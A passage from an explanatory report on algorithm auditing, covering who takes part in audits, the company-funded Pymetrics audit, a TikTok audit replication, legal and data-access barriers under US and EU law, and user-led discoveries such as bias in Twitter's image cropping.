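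An audit that sorts everyone into women and men cannot detect how a system treats non-binary people. Looking at gender alone, as 12 of the 38 audits did, can also hide a failure that affects some women much more than others. Bandy illustrates this with Gender Shades, where one of the three systems misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. A comparison of all men with all women would have shown a smaller gap, because the system did better on lighter-skinned women.

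Disability and caste are missing from the reviewers' list of audited attributes. The reviewers added an attribute whenever they came across an audit that examined it, and they ended up with gender, race, age, nationality, religion, sexuality, social and economic background, and appearance.

Simple categories are sometimes hard to avoid. If 1% of a panel of 1,000 users are non-binary, the auditor has ten people to study, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Official statistics and platforms' own records may also include only two gender categories. Non-expert auditors would face the same difficulties.

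This does not excuse every omission. An auditor who writes the queries or invents the accounts can include any identity the system accepts, however small its share of the population. One team in the review, for example, tested generative AI with identities such as genderqueer and genderfluid. Where auditors could have done this and did not, the omission was a choice, and people from the missing groups would have been well placed to question it.

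### How often auditors involve affected people

A review of papers cannot show what auditors do in private work for companies, so for *Who Audits the Auditors?* Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) asked auditors directly. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to auditing, held ten interviews and ran an online survey in September and October 2021. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit. Most of the others were researchers or campaigners.

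Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about involving the people most at risk of harm, 19 (41%) called this involvement critical to their work. Only two (4%) linked to a description of their methods that showed they had involved them.

The second figure is better evidence that involvement goes unrecorded than that it rarely happens, because few auditors documented anything. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven gave one, and four linked to results. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients. If the two who documented involvement were among those seven, they were a substantial minority of the auditors whose methods anyone could inspect.

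The 41% figure is also imprecise. Even if the 46 auditors were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 56%. The sample was not random, since 95 of the 152 replies came through a public link that the researchers shared on social media and in a newsletter.

Auditors' other answers suggest that they favour what they can measure. More than three-quarters said they assess a system's accuracy and fairness on training or sample data, while about half check whether people can report harm or appeal against a decision. Thirty-five per cent were unfamiliar with public reporting of harm or left it out of their audits, and another 30% considered the public's reports but did not treat them as critical.

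The auditors ranked companies' unwillingness to allow an audit and the cost of an audit above all other barriers. Interviewees said company lawyers often prefer not to know about a fault, because knowing could make the company liable for it. Auditors gave a similar account in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), which also noted that companies had no obligation to hire auditors.

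Permission to start did not bring much power. Of the 43 auditors who answered questions about what they lacked:

- 65% had no commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time;
- 53% could not require changes before the system's release;
- 42% lacked access to reports of harm made after release; and
- 35% lacked access to people who had used the system or would do so.

Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the company never made. Half of the third-party auditors reported a lack of data or technical access, but no internal auditor did.

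Non-experts would face most of these obstacles too, and probably more severely. A company that turns away a professional firm is unlikely to open its records to a tenants' association. Consultation may also change little if the company does not want to act on it. An internal audit lead at a social media company recalled sessions that produced plenty of sticky notes and perhaps a few adjustments to a product, but had never seen them change the model, the code or the data.

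Of the 46 auditors surveyed, 27 regarded the involvement of affected people as less than critical, and no client obliged them to take that view. On this point the survey supports the critics, although it cannot show whether audits that involved people found more harms.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also left out many people who might provide a comparison, because their survey focused on professional auditors and did not systematically include community-based audits. They received one reply each from auditors in Africa, Asia and South America, and did not ask about respondents' demographics.

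They suggest considering formal accreditation for auditors, partly because some auditors worried about careless work by others, but warn that it could shut out journalists, independent researchers and community groups. Survey respondents were unenthusiastic about accreditation, and 75 of them ranked it last among the possible regulations.

### When the company pays for the audit

Because companies can refuse an audit, an auditor may have to accept their terms. In 2020 Pymetrics, which sells hiring games, paid Northeastern University to audit its software. The resulting paper provoked a dispute about whether such an audit can be independent.

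To build a model for an employer, Pymetrics asks successful employees, typically 50 to 100, to play 12 games. The software learns how their play differs from other people's and recommends applicants who play similarly. Before release, the company tests the model on more than 10,000 past players who have disclosed their gender and ethnicity, and compares the groups' pass rates.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, checked whether this comparison worked as the company claimed. They read the code, then tried to get a biased model past the test by supplying distorted data about an employer's existing staff, but did not succeed.

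When players skipped a game, the software filled the gap with the median score. This could have been unfair because the amount of missing data and the pattern of play differed between some groups. The auditors tried other ways of filling the gaps, and the results barely changed.

One weakness was that nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing a model without checking it for bias. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

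The audit was technically careful, and the dispute was mostly about the questions it left out. Before starting, the auditors agreed not to challenge the company's choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and gender.

Software can satisfy the rule for sex and for race separately but fail it when the two are combined. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the software passes 60 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 40 Black women. Overall, 55% of men and 45% of women pass, a ratio of 0.82, which is just above the rule's minimum of 0.8. The rates for white and Black applicants are also 55% and 45%, so that comparison satisfies the rule too. But Black women pass at only two-thirds of the rate for white men, which is below the minimum.

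The paper gives a legal reason for leaving such combinations out. US regulators did not recognise them as protected groups, so a company that chose a less accurate model to treat them equally might face a legal challenge. The auditors said that judging the games themselves was beyond their abilities as computer scientists.

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) contains the most detailed criticism of the Pymetrics audit. FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness in computing, had published the audit paper. Four of that paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. Young and colleagues doubted that the paper would have appeared if the results had contradicted the company's claims.

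They drew on evidence from medicine, where trials paid for by drug companies tend to favour the sponsor. Each trial may be rigorous, but sponsors can influence which results get published and how researchers interpret them. By the same reasoning, the Pymetrics audit could be accurate and still belong to a misleading body of research.

The critics also faulted the conference. Its reviewers may not have known who paid for the audit, because they did not see authors' names and the conference did not require full disclosure of funding during review. Christo Wilson, the lead auditor, sat on the executive committee when the conference accepted the paper.

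The auditors had anticipated the objection about money. They argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, only people who could afford to work for nothing could do them, and graduate students would have to work without pay. Instead of refusing the company's money, they adopted safeguards. The company paid the university, not the auditors personally, and did so before seeing the findings. The auditors kept their tests secret and could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report on a web page called *Algorithm Audits*. The university team had written the report without the company.

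These measures make it unlikely that Pymetrics paid for a false result. They do not resolve the complaint about scope, because the contract fixed the audit's limits before work began. The right to publish unfavorable results was also never tested, because Pymetrics passed the audit.

The problem arose mainly from the company's control over access, so replacing the professors with non-experts would not by itself have solved it. Job applicants under the same contract would have faced the same limits, and without a contract they would not have seen the code. Still, applicants had no part in the agreement, and they might well have asked whether the games had anything to do with the job.

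The law has since reduced companies' discretion. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish audits showing how different sex and racial groups fare. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected and analysed the documents that employers produced under it. The auditing firm BABL AI has also audited the Pymetrics games, now part of Harver, under the law, and its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) concluded that they met the required standards. The compulsory audit still compares pass rates between groups.

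### Repeating the TikTok audits

Even an independent, well-designed audit can go out of date. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, researchers at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia tried to repeat two sock-puppet audits. Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman published the first in 2022, and Karan Vombatkere and others published the second in 2024. Both audits tested which kinds of user behaviour most change the "For You" feed, TikTok's personalised stream of videos.

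The Slovak team collected its data in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman's work. It ran 17 scenarios, each with two new accounts. One account only watched videos. In most scenarios, the other did one thing differently, such as liking videos about pets or food. Each pair was meant to watch 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. If the two feeds differed more than those of two identical accounts, the action had probably affected the feed.

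Many of the obstacles came from the earlier researchers. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to the other team's code did not work. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch a video, and their descriptions sometimes differed from the code. Without a record of the videos that the original accounts saw, nobody could tell whether the algorithm had changed or only the content. Some accounts were also designed to watch a smaller proportion of the videos they were supposed to prefer than of the rest, which may have produced wrong answers.

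TikTok itself caused other problems. The original accounts had followed a sports event that was long over. Advertisements now made up about a quarter of the feed, and livestreams about one item in 20. The structure of the web pages changed several times during the study, so the team had to rewrite its software. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In all, the replication took about nine person-months.

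Some of the findings were very different the second time.

| | Earlier audits | 2025 repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of feeds for two identical accounts | 35% | 10% |
| Action with the strongest effect | Following a creator | Watching a video |
| Effect of watching more than 75% of a video | Little extra effect | Strong effect when an account watched it four times over |
| Share of videos matching an account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

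Only the last finding held up reasonably well. But the team acknowledges that the new results are fragile too. When it asked TikTok for the accounts' records under European data protection law, most of the likes and follows were missing. TikTok apparently did not register these actions when an account used the website instead of the phone app. So following a creator may have seemed to have little effect in 2025 because the system never took it into account. The team also ran most scenarios only once.

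The choice of measure also had a large effect. The team compared videos by their hashtags, the labels that creators attach to videos. Under a strict measure, two videos that share two out of ten hashtags are 20% similar, while under a lenient one, a single shared hashtag makes them 100% similar. On the strict measure, feeds in the United States were 25% to 38% similar to each other, but most feeds from other countries were only about a tenth as similar to them. On the lenient measure, similarity was 80% to 90% within the United States and around 65% across countries. A researcher could therefore use the same data to present the effect of location as decisive or as fairly modest.

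The replication is good evidence that the earlier findings are unsafe to rely on now. It does not prove that they were wrong when published, because the platform, the content and the method had all changed. It also does not give a failure rate for the field, because it covered only two audits of one platform, TikTok, which accounts for just five of the 176 audits in the larger review.

Researchers are responsible for the missing code and vague descriptions in their published audits, and could fix both by releasing their materials and describing their methods fully. Involving the public would not fix these problems. Non-experts might do worse at first, since someone who posts a screenshot seldom records the account's history or settings. Changes to a platform, however, affect every auditor.

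Ordinary users could help make behaviour in audits more realistic and keep audits going for years, the two things the Slovak team most wanted. Their accounts are real, so TikTok has less reason to ban them, and many already use the phone app, where likes and follows register properly. A standing panel of volunteers could show when a feed changed. Finding out why would still take controlled tests, and someone would have to maintain the software and keep the panel going after the first paper came out.

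## Legal, data, money and career barriers to auditing

A standing panel of TikTok users would probably break TikTok's rules if software recorded their feeds. In 2021 the company's terms of service let people scrape content for non-commercial purposes. By the end of 2022, Urman and colleagues report, the terms banned automated data extraction for any purpose. Volunteers could still write down by hand what they saw.

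Barriers like these affect every outside auditor, but they are hardest on people who have no employer to sign applications or answer a company's lawyers. Most of the remedies so far are meant for researchers.

### How terms of service create legal risk

Terms of service are a contract between a platform and its users. A platform can close the account of anyone who breaks them and may be able to sue. In the United States, auditors also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization".

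Companies have little reason to write narrower terms, because a blanket ban is easy to write and has no obvious downside for them. Urman and colleagues describe a conversation with a representative of a large platform who was interested in a study that had scraped it. The representative said the company did not object to research, but kept the ban because competitors might otherwise collect its data in bulk. Another platform told one of the researchers that automated collection was fine, but its legal department then advised against giving any confirmation that the researcher could show to a journal.

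Informal tolerance of this kind helps researchers who have contacts at the company, but a member of the public who reads the terms will see only the ban.

### What *Sandvig v. Barr* decided

The best-known US ruling on the subject is *Sandvig v. Barr*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in March 2020. Four academics and a journalism organisation brought the case in June 2016. It kept Christian Sandvig's name, but by the end only Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer science professors at Northeastern University, still had a live claim. Wilson later led the Pymetrics audit.

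The two professors planned to create fictitious job seekers and jobs on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster, then test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. They would label each profile and advertisement as fake. The sites' terms prohibited false information, and the professors argued that prosecuting them under the Act for breaking those terms would violate their right to free speech.

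Judge John Bates held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. The crime requires bypassing an "authentication gate", such as a password check that establishes who the user is. Logging in with someone else's password could therefore be a crime, but opening an account under an invented name and logging in with that account's own password is not.

The judge reasoned that terms of service do not give people fair warning that they are committing a crime, because the terms are long and change often, and few people read them. The judge added that if breaking them were a crime, every website owner could in effect write criminal law, and that courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

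Since the research was not a crime, the judge did not decide whether the Constitution protected it, and he dismissed the case as moot. The ruling therefore created no right to audit. The District Court also left several questions open:

- whether a platform can win a civil claim against an auditor who breaks its terms;
- whether a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop, withdraws a person's permission to visit a public website; and
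- whether an auditor may use false or borrowed business details to pass a check, as Wilson had once done with borrowed details on the jobs site CareerBuilder.

Courts outside the District of Columbia do not have to follow the decision, as Security Boulevard's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) pointed out. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), on Eric Goldman's blog, called the uncertainty over letters bizarre, because a letter might carry more legal weight than the terms even though it is not a contract.

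The decision helps non-experts in principle. It depended on what the professors would do, not on their being academics, so the same reasoning would protect a job applicant who created the same fake profiles. But bringing such a case could be harder for a non-expert. The government argued that the professors had no concrete plans, and the judge disagreed partly because they had already obtained funding and ethics approval. A plaintiff with neither would have needed other proof, as well as the means to pursue a case for almost four years.

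Companies can still threaten auditors with civil claims. Sandvig warns that researchers may not be able to afford a lawsuit even if they would win it. Urman and colleagues list several disputes, including one between Meta and New York University researchers whose tool highlighted the targeting of political advertisements. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, came under pressure to end a study of Instagram after threats of legal action. Marsh and Seiling (2026) write in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X, formerly Twitter, has more recently been especially aggressive in suing researchers over data access.

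### One audit proposal, three auditors

The same legal risk has different consequences for different people. Suppose three people in the United States each want to run the jobs-site test from *Sandvig v. Barr*. One is a tenured professor, one is a researcher on a short contract and a temporary visa, and one is a job applicant with no institution.

A professor or a researcher on a visa who wants to run an audit starts by asking a university lawyer. In the experience of Urman and colleagues, the lawyer typically says no, because lawyers gain nothing by approving a project that might be illegal. An ethics board typically replies that the question is outside its responsibilities. Researchers often go ahead anyway, since others collect similar data, but without explicit protection from the university.

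The job applicant has nobody to ask and can start at once, without an ethics review.

Now suppose the company finds the accounts and threatens to sue all three.

A professor who audits an algorithm can usually count on the university's legal department and will keep their job. The main risk is to their reputation, because one accusation of unethical research can outweigh years of uncontroversial work.

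An auditor on a visa may get no legal help from their university in a dispute over an audit. If they lose their next contract because of the dispute, they could also lose the right to live in the country. An accusation of illegal activity might lead the government to revoke the visa. A cautious person in this position would not start the audit.

The job applicant has no academic career to lose, but must find and pay a lawyer or give in. The company can also close the applicant's real account, which the applicant may use to look for work.

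Nobody knows how many audits such fears have prevented, because abandoned proposals rarely leave a record. Most of the evidence is researchers' testimony, some of it sworn. Mislove, for example, told the District Court that the risk of exposing his students to prosecution weighed heavily on his mind.

Sandvig suggests that tenured academics should take on the risky audits. This would protect junior colleagues but do nothing for the job applicant, and it would leave the choice of what to audit to tenured academics, among whom white men are overrepresented.

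### Who gets data from the platforms

An auditor who wants to avoid breaking the terms can ask the platform for data. Many platforms have offered researchers an application programming interface, or API, through which software can request data.

Twitter's academic API was one of the most useful APIs, but the company did not explain its access decisions or allow appeals. Among Urman and colleagues, some never got access, while others got it, lost it and regained it years later without learning why. The group also helped many students apply, and saw Twitter approve some applications and reject others that were virtually identical. This suggests that the content of an application did not always decide the outcome, although the comparison was not a controlled test.

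Even this access did not last. Twitter withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

In other programmes, panels or colleagues have chosen the researchers. Social Science One, which gives chosen researchers access to Facebook data, judges proposals partly on academic merit, the team's qualifications and the likely benefit to society. Of the 13 lead researchers in its first round, only two appeared to be women, and one of them shared the role with a man.

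Urman and colleagues do not claim that this proves bias, because the programme did not publish its success rates. If every applicant had the same chance, a result this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time if half of the applicants were women, and about 20% of the time if 30% were.

Meta later worked with academics on an experiment that gave some Facebook users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. Outsiders cannot run such an experiment alone, because only the company can change what real users see. All 19 researchers involved had US affiliations, although one was also at the University of Amsterdam. A related study had 30 authors, only one of whom worked mainly outside the United States. Two US-based academics had chosen the team, partly from people who had already gained access through Social Science One.

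Researchers who get access may still receive poor data. For *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, Efstratiou (2025) sent identical queries to YouTube's search API over 12 weeks. The results were highly inconsistent, and YouTube's documentation did not explain why. Efstratiou concluded that it was nearly impossible to get a representative sample of older videos, especially from periods when few people were interested in the topic.

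TikTok's interface for researchers has gaps too. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) describes a test based on the videos that TikTok showed to logged-out visitors in Germany during one week in May 2025. The researchers scraped a list of each creator's videos, chose ten that were at least three days old, and tried to retrieve them through the official interface. They obtained all ten for only 69.3% of creators. The figure excludes Canadian accounts, whose videos were not available through the interface at all. In this test, scraping, which TikTok's terms prohibit, gave a more complete record than the official interface.

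### What an audit costs

Audits take a lot of time. Researchers in Slovakia needed about nine person-months to repeat two TikTok audits. Assuming 160 hours per person-month, a volunteer working five hours a week would need about five and a half years to do the same work.

An audit of what real people see can require a large team. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) describes Robin, a tool built at the University of Amsterdam to monitor what personalised services show to individual users. Nine authors and ten other people contributed to the project, including software developers, designers and three researchers who worked on legal and ethical safeguards. The university, the European Research Council and a grant from the SIDN Fonds funded it.

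Data can be expensive as well. X offered approved researchers a level of access that anyone else could buy for $5,000 or more a month. A rejected applicant would have to pay at least $60,000 for a year of access, plus the wages of anyone hired to analyse the data.

Software may reduce the labour, but it will not lower X's prices or cover legal fees. Some tests cost less, such as a few dozen manual searches in a neglected language. Non-experts can afford these, but they will find only faults large enough to show up in a small sample.

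### Do privacy and misuse justify the restrictions?

Platforms say they restrict access to protect their users. When the EU was preparing new data access rights, platforms argued that their records were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

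The concern about privacy is reasonable. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic who had built a personality quiz. Records of what someone watched or searched for can reveal an illness or a political opinion, and removing the person's name may not hide who they are.

But platforms have not applied the argument consistently. Weller noted that they regularly sell data to paying customers. For $5,000 a month, X sold the same access that it refused to most researchers, and a customer's ability to pay does not show that they will store the data safely.

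Urman and colleagues found no evidence that the usual screening of applicants prevents wrongdoing. This does not show that screening fails, since effective screening would leave few incidents to count. But the researchers have helped more than 50 academics seek platform data, and in their experience, whether an applicant gets access can depend on their nationality or their university's prestige, neither of which measures data security.

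Platforms also want to stop competitors from copying their content. A company can write terms that distinguish this copying from auditing, as TikTok did when it allowed non-commercial scraping, but it may find the distinction hard to enforce.

The privacy argument is strongest for internal records about other people, where it supports strict rules on storage and publication. It is much weaker for audits that collect little about anyone else, and is not a good reason to prevent them. An audit that uses a fake account records what a platform recommends to an invented user, and people who record their own search results reveal mainly their own information.

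### Public data under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers data. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, distinguishes two kinds of access.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What the public can see on the service | Restricted data that the company holds |
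| Who handles the request | The platform | A national regulator |
| Must the researcher belong to a research institution? | No | Yes |
| Must the researcher be in the EU? | No | No |
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

In both cases, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights.

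X shows how a platform can obstruct the right to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to X's treatment of researchers. A US congressional committee published the decision in January 2026.

Marsh and Seiling are not neutral, since Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which had tried and failed to get data from X, but their analysis relies on the Commission's own findings. For five months after the right to data access took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission that only three employees, all part-time, assessed them. It also turned away researchers outside the EU and steered rejected applicants towards its paid service.

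The Commission ruled that X could not reject people because of where they lived or because they had no affiliation. It also found that a contractual ban on scraping public data contradicts Article 40(12) when it applies to researchers who meet the conditions. These researchers do not need permission in advance, but if X blocks them, they must contact the company and show that they qualify.

This right gives auditors a better legal position than *Sandvig v. Barr* gave those in America, and it is the remedy most open to non-experts. The Commission accepts small and qualitative studies, so a group of users examining harassment during an election might qualify without a university. They would still need to convince X that their project was research and that they could protect the data, which would probably be harder for them than for an academic. It remains unclear how to challenge an unfounded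 refusal. The right also covers only publicly visible data, so it does not obviously protect fake accounts.

X has since agreed to provide free API access and process applications faster, under a plan that the Commission accepted in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. The company has six months to carry out the plan. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had found it inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026).

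A court could still reject the European Commission's reading of the law. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the case against it, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the company (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission has also preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta denied researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, 2025, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*).

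### Vetted access to restricted data

Many questions require data that the public cannot see, such as which posts a platform showed to whom. An auditor needs access under Article 40(4) to answer them.

A researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base. The local regulator can give an opinion, but the one where the platform is based decides. If it approves the application, it grants the researcher "vetted researcher" status and orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can suggest how to provide access, but the regulator decides under the detailed rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

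In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the earliest applications. Their team was two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities. They wanted TikTok data, including internal moderation guidelines, to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the team had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work.

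They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected them on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, for failing five of the seven criteria. They had not justified the data they wanted in enough detail, or proved that they could keep it secure. They had also not established that they were researchers, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages.

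Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had treated a legal procedure like a grant application. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Researchers at different universities may also need a contract that settles who is liable if data leaks. Some of Goanta and Iamnitchi's difficulties came from applying before the regulators had published guidance, but they still accept that access to such sensitive data should carry a heavy burden of proof.

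Later applicants had more guidance, but regulators had not approved any applications by mid-September 2026, according to Bruns. Applicants must have a data management plan, assess the risks to privacy and comply with international security standards. They must apply twice to compare two platforms.

The volume of applications may cause further delays. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next* reports an official survey in which 103 researchers planned to apply within a year, with about 600 applications between them. Much of this work will fall on Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services at the time of its *Researcher survey report* (2025).

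The procedure improves on Twitter's old programme in that a public authority decides and gives reasons, which should help able researchers who lack contacts at the company. However, it will still favour universities that can afford the necessary staff.

People outside research institutions cannot apply. They could suggest a question to a university team, but the team probably couldn't share the data with them, because Goanta and Iamnitchi expect access contracts to limit it to the researchers. A tenants' group could therefore help start an audit but have no way to check the result.

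### What this means for chatbots

According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission extended these rules to ChatGPT in August 2026. It classified ChatGPT as a search engine because the chatbot can search the web and the Act has no category for large AI services.

Article 40(12) may have limited use here, because most conversations with a chatbot are private. An auditor who wants to know what ChatGPT tells other people would probably have to use the vetted route, which requires an affiliation.

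Anyone with an account can test the answers they receive. That includes red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful or forbidden output to find its failures. But a right to data does not stop a company from closing a tester's account. Non-experts can already produce evidence by using the product, so protection against suspension could matter more to them than access to the company's records.

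### The UK taskforce's proposals

The UK is still deciding how to give researchers access to social media data. In September 2026 the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, an independent group of experts, proposed three routes. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) summarises them.

The taskforce wants clearer official guidance on public-interest scraping soon, and Boutopoulou, its report's lead author, says that a statutory safe harbour could follow. This would be a law that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions, and whether it helped non-experts would depend on those conditions. Rules about conduct, such as collecting only public data and storing it securely, could let anyone qualify, but a requirement to work for a university would limit the safe harbour to people who already have some protection.

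Data donation would involve far more of the public. Users would hand over their own records through a standard process, with better ways to seek redress, and might eventually be able to share data continuously. This would solve the technical problem of maintaining a volunteer panel, but researchers would still choose the questions unless a project was set up otherwise.

The taskforce's largest proposal is an independent body, set up by law, that would accredit researchers and manage secure access to data that platforms do not make public. Parliament created powers for a researcher-access framework in 2025, but the body's governance, funding and design are still undecided. An accreditation system with published criteria could help a lecturer at a little-known university who has no contacts at Meta. It would help a residents' group only if the body accredited community organisations or let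 them propose questions for accredited researchers.

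## Harms that users found in deployed systems

People don't need accreditation to notice faults in products they already use. The evidence for everyday algorithm auditing comes mainly from case studies. Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases and examined four closely: two about how Twitter cropped photographs, one about reviews on Yelp and one about hotel scores on Booking.com. The users were right about Booking.com and partly right about Twitter, but their suspicions about Yelp remained unproven.

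### The four stages of an everyday audit

Shen and colleagues divide an everyday audit into four stages:

- initiation, when one or more users come across behaviour that seems harmful;
- raising awareness, when they tell other people, some of whom may join in;
- hypothesising and testing, when users suggest explanations and try out inputs to check them; and
- remediation, when something changes as a result.

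Users may skip a stage, return to an earlier one or give up before anything changes. They usually start an audit by accident, although they are more likely to spot a fault if they already have a similar one in mind.

Remediation can mean press coverage, legal action or a change to the system. Sometimes users work around the fault themselves. For example, TikTok users who concluded that the app was suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour commented on those videos to help them spread. A company's repair may not last. Google announced in 2020 that it had fixed gender stereotypes in its translations, but in 2021 users found them again in other languages.

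### Twitter's image cropping

From 2018, Twitter used machine learning to decide which part of a photograph to show in a preview. A model trained on records of people's eye movements scored each part of the picture for how likely it was to attract attention. The software then cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point. If a tall picture had a face at each end, only one could appear in the preview.

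The audit began by accident on 18 September 2020, when Colin Madland, a doctoral student, was tweeting that Zoom's virtual background kept erasing a Black colleague's head. Madland posted a screenshot of the two of them side by side, and Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He swapped the two halves of the picture and got the same result.

Other users saw the thread and posted pictures of their own. *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* (Höppner, 2020) attributes the best-known test to the programmer Tony Arcieri. In it, Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell appeared at opposite ends of a tall picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. News organisations soon covered the story.

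Users also tested rival explanations. Some suggested that the software picked McConnell over Obama because McConnell's tie was red and Obama's was blue, but it still picked McConnell when a tester swapped the ties. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or used cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer joined the discussion and explained that the software did not use facial recognition.

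Vinay Prabhu, a researcher on algorithmic bias, ran a more controlled test with standardised portraits. Gizmodo Australia reported that Twitter's software selected the Black face in 52 of 92 pictures. This is not evidence of bias in either direction, because an unbiased system would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

On 1 October, less than two weeks after Madland's tweet and before anyone had reliably measured the bias, Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping. In March 2021 it began testing a version of the app that showed photographs of standard shapes in full, and in May it released this version to everyone.

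### What Twitter's own tests found

Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes how the company tested its image-cropping software for bias before releasing it. Staff put two faces in one picture in random order and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female. The company said its analyses had not shown racial or gender bias.

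Twitter's experts had therefore thought of the harm that users later reported, but their test was probably too small to detect it. If the software selected the white face 54% of the time, the rate that Twitter measured later, it would select about 108 white faces and 92 Black ones in 200 trials, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A test of that size would detect a bias that small, at the usual level of statistical significance, only about one time in five.

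After the complaints, Twitter ran a much larger test. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) drew 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photographs for each comparison, which gave a margin of error of about one percentage point. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane then tested the software independently, using 500 pictures for each comparison, all with the same tall shape as the Obama and McConnell picture.

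The table shows how often the software selected the first group named. An unbiased system would do so 50% of the time. In the independent test, each of the first two figures combines four comparisons.

| Comparison | Twitter's study | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| White people over Black people | 54% | 70% |
| Women over men | 58% | 66% |
| White women over Black women | 57% | 82% |
| White men over Black men | 52% | 59% |
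| White women over Black men | 63.5% | 90% |

According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), users had reported that the cropping software selected white people over Black people and men over women. Both studies found that it did favor white people over Black people, but that it selected women more often than men.

The studies found bias in the same direction but of different sizes, which depended heavily on the pictures. Prabhu and colleagues warn that changing the shape, lighting or background could radically alter the result. In Twitter's study, the preference for white men over Black men reversed when the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining the two. Yee and colleagues suspected, but did not establish, that the software responded to contrast, because lighter skin stands out against the dark backgrounds common in their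 photographs.

Yee and colleagues also argued that a perfect 50–50 split would not have solved the problem, because people would still have had no say in how they appeared. Users had made the same complaint, which does not depend on a measurement of bias. This lack of say was the main reason the researchers recommended replacing automatic cropping.

### The complaint about women's bodies

Users had noticed another problem with the same software in January 2019. A technology news site tweeted an article with a picture of two women and two men. The preview showed the men's heads but cut off the women's and focused on their chests. A researcher pointed this out, but only a handful of people joined the discussion and hardly anyone ran a test. The complaint resurfaced in September 2020, after the racial cropping case, but again few people tested it.

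Shen and colleagues could not explain why one complaint spread and the other did not. The people who started them had similarly large followings. One possibility is that the Black Lives Matter movement had made users more alert to racism in 2020.

Yee and colleagues later examined the picture from the article and found that several points had almost equal scores. Choosing the second-highest-scoring point would have moved the crop from the bottom half to the top, so a tiny difference in score decided who appeared. Everyone who posted that picture would have got the same crop.

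Twitter's researchers examined 100 photographs of women and 100 of men to check whether the software focused on women's bodies more generally. The crop missed the head in at most three photographs from each group, usually because the software had focused on something like the number on a sports shirt. Twitter reported no evidence of bias.

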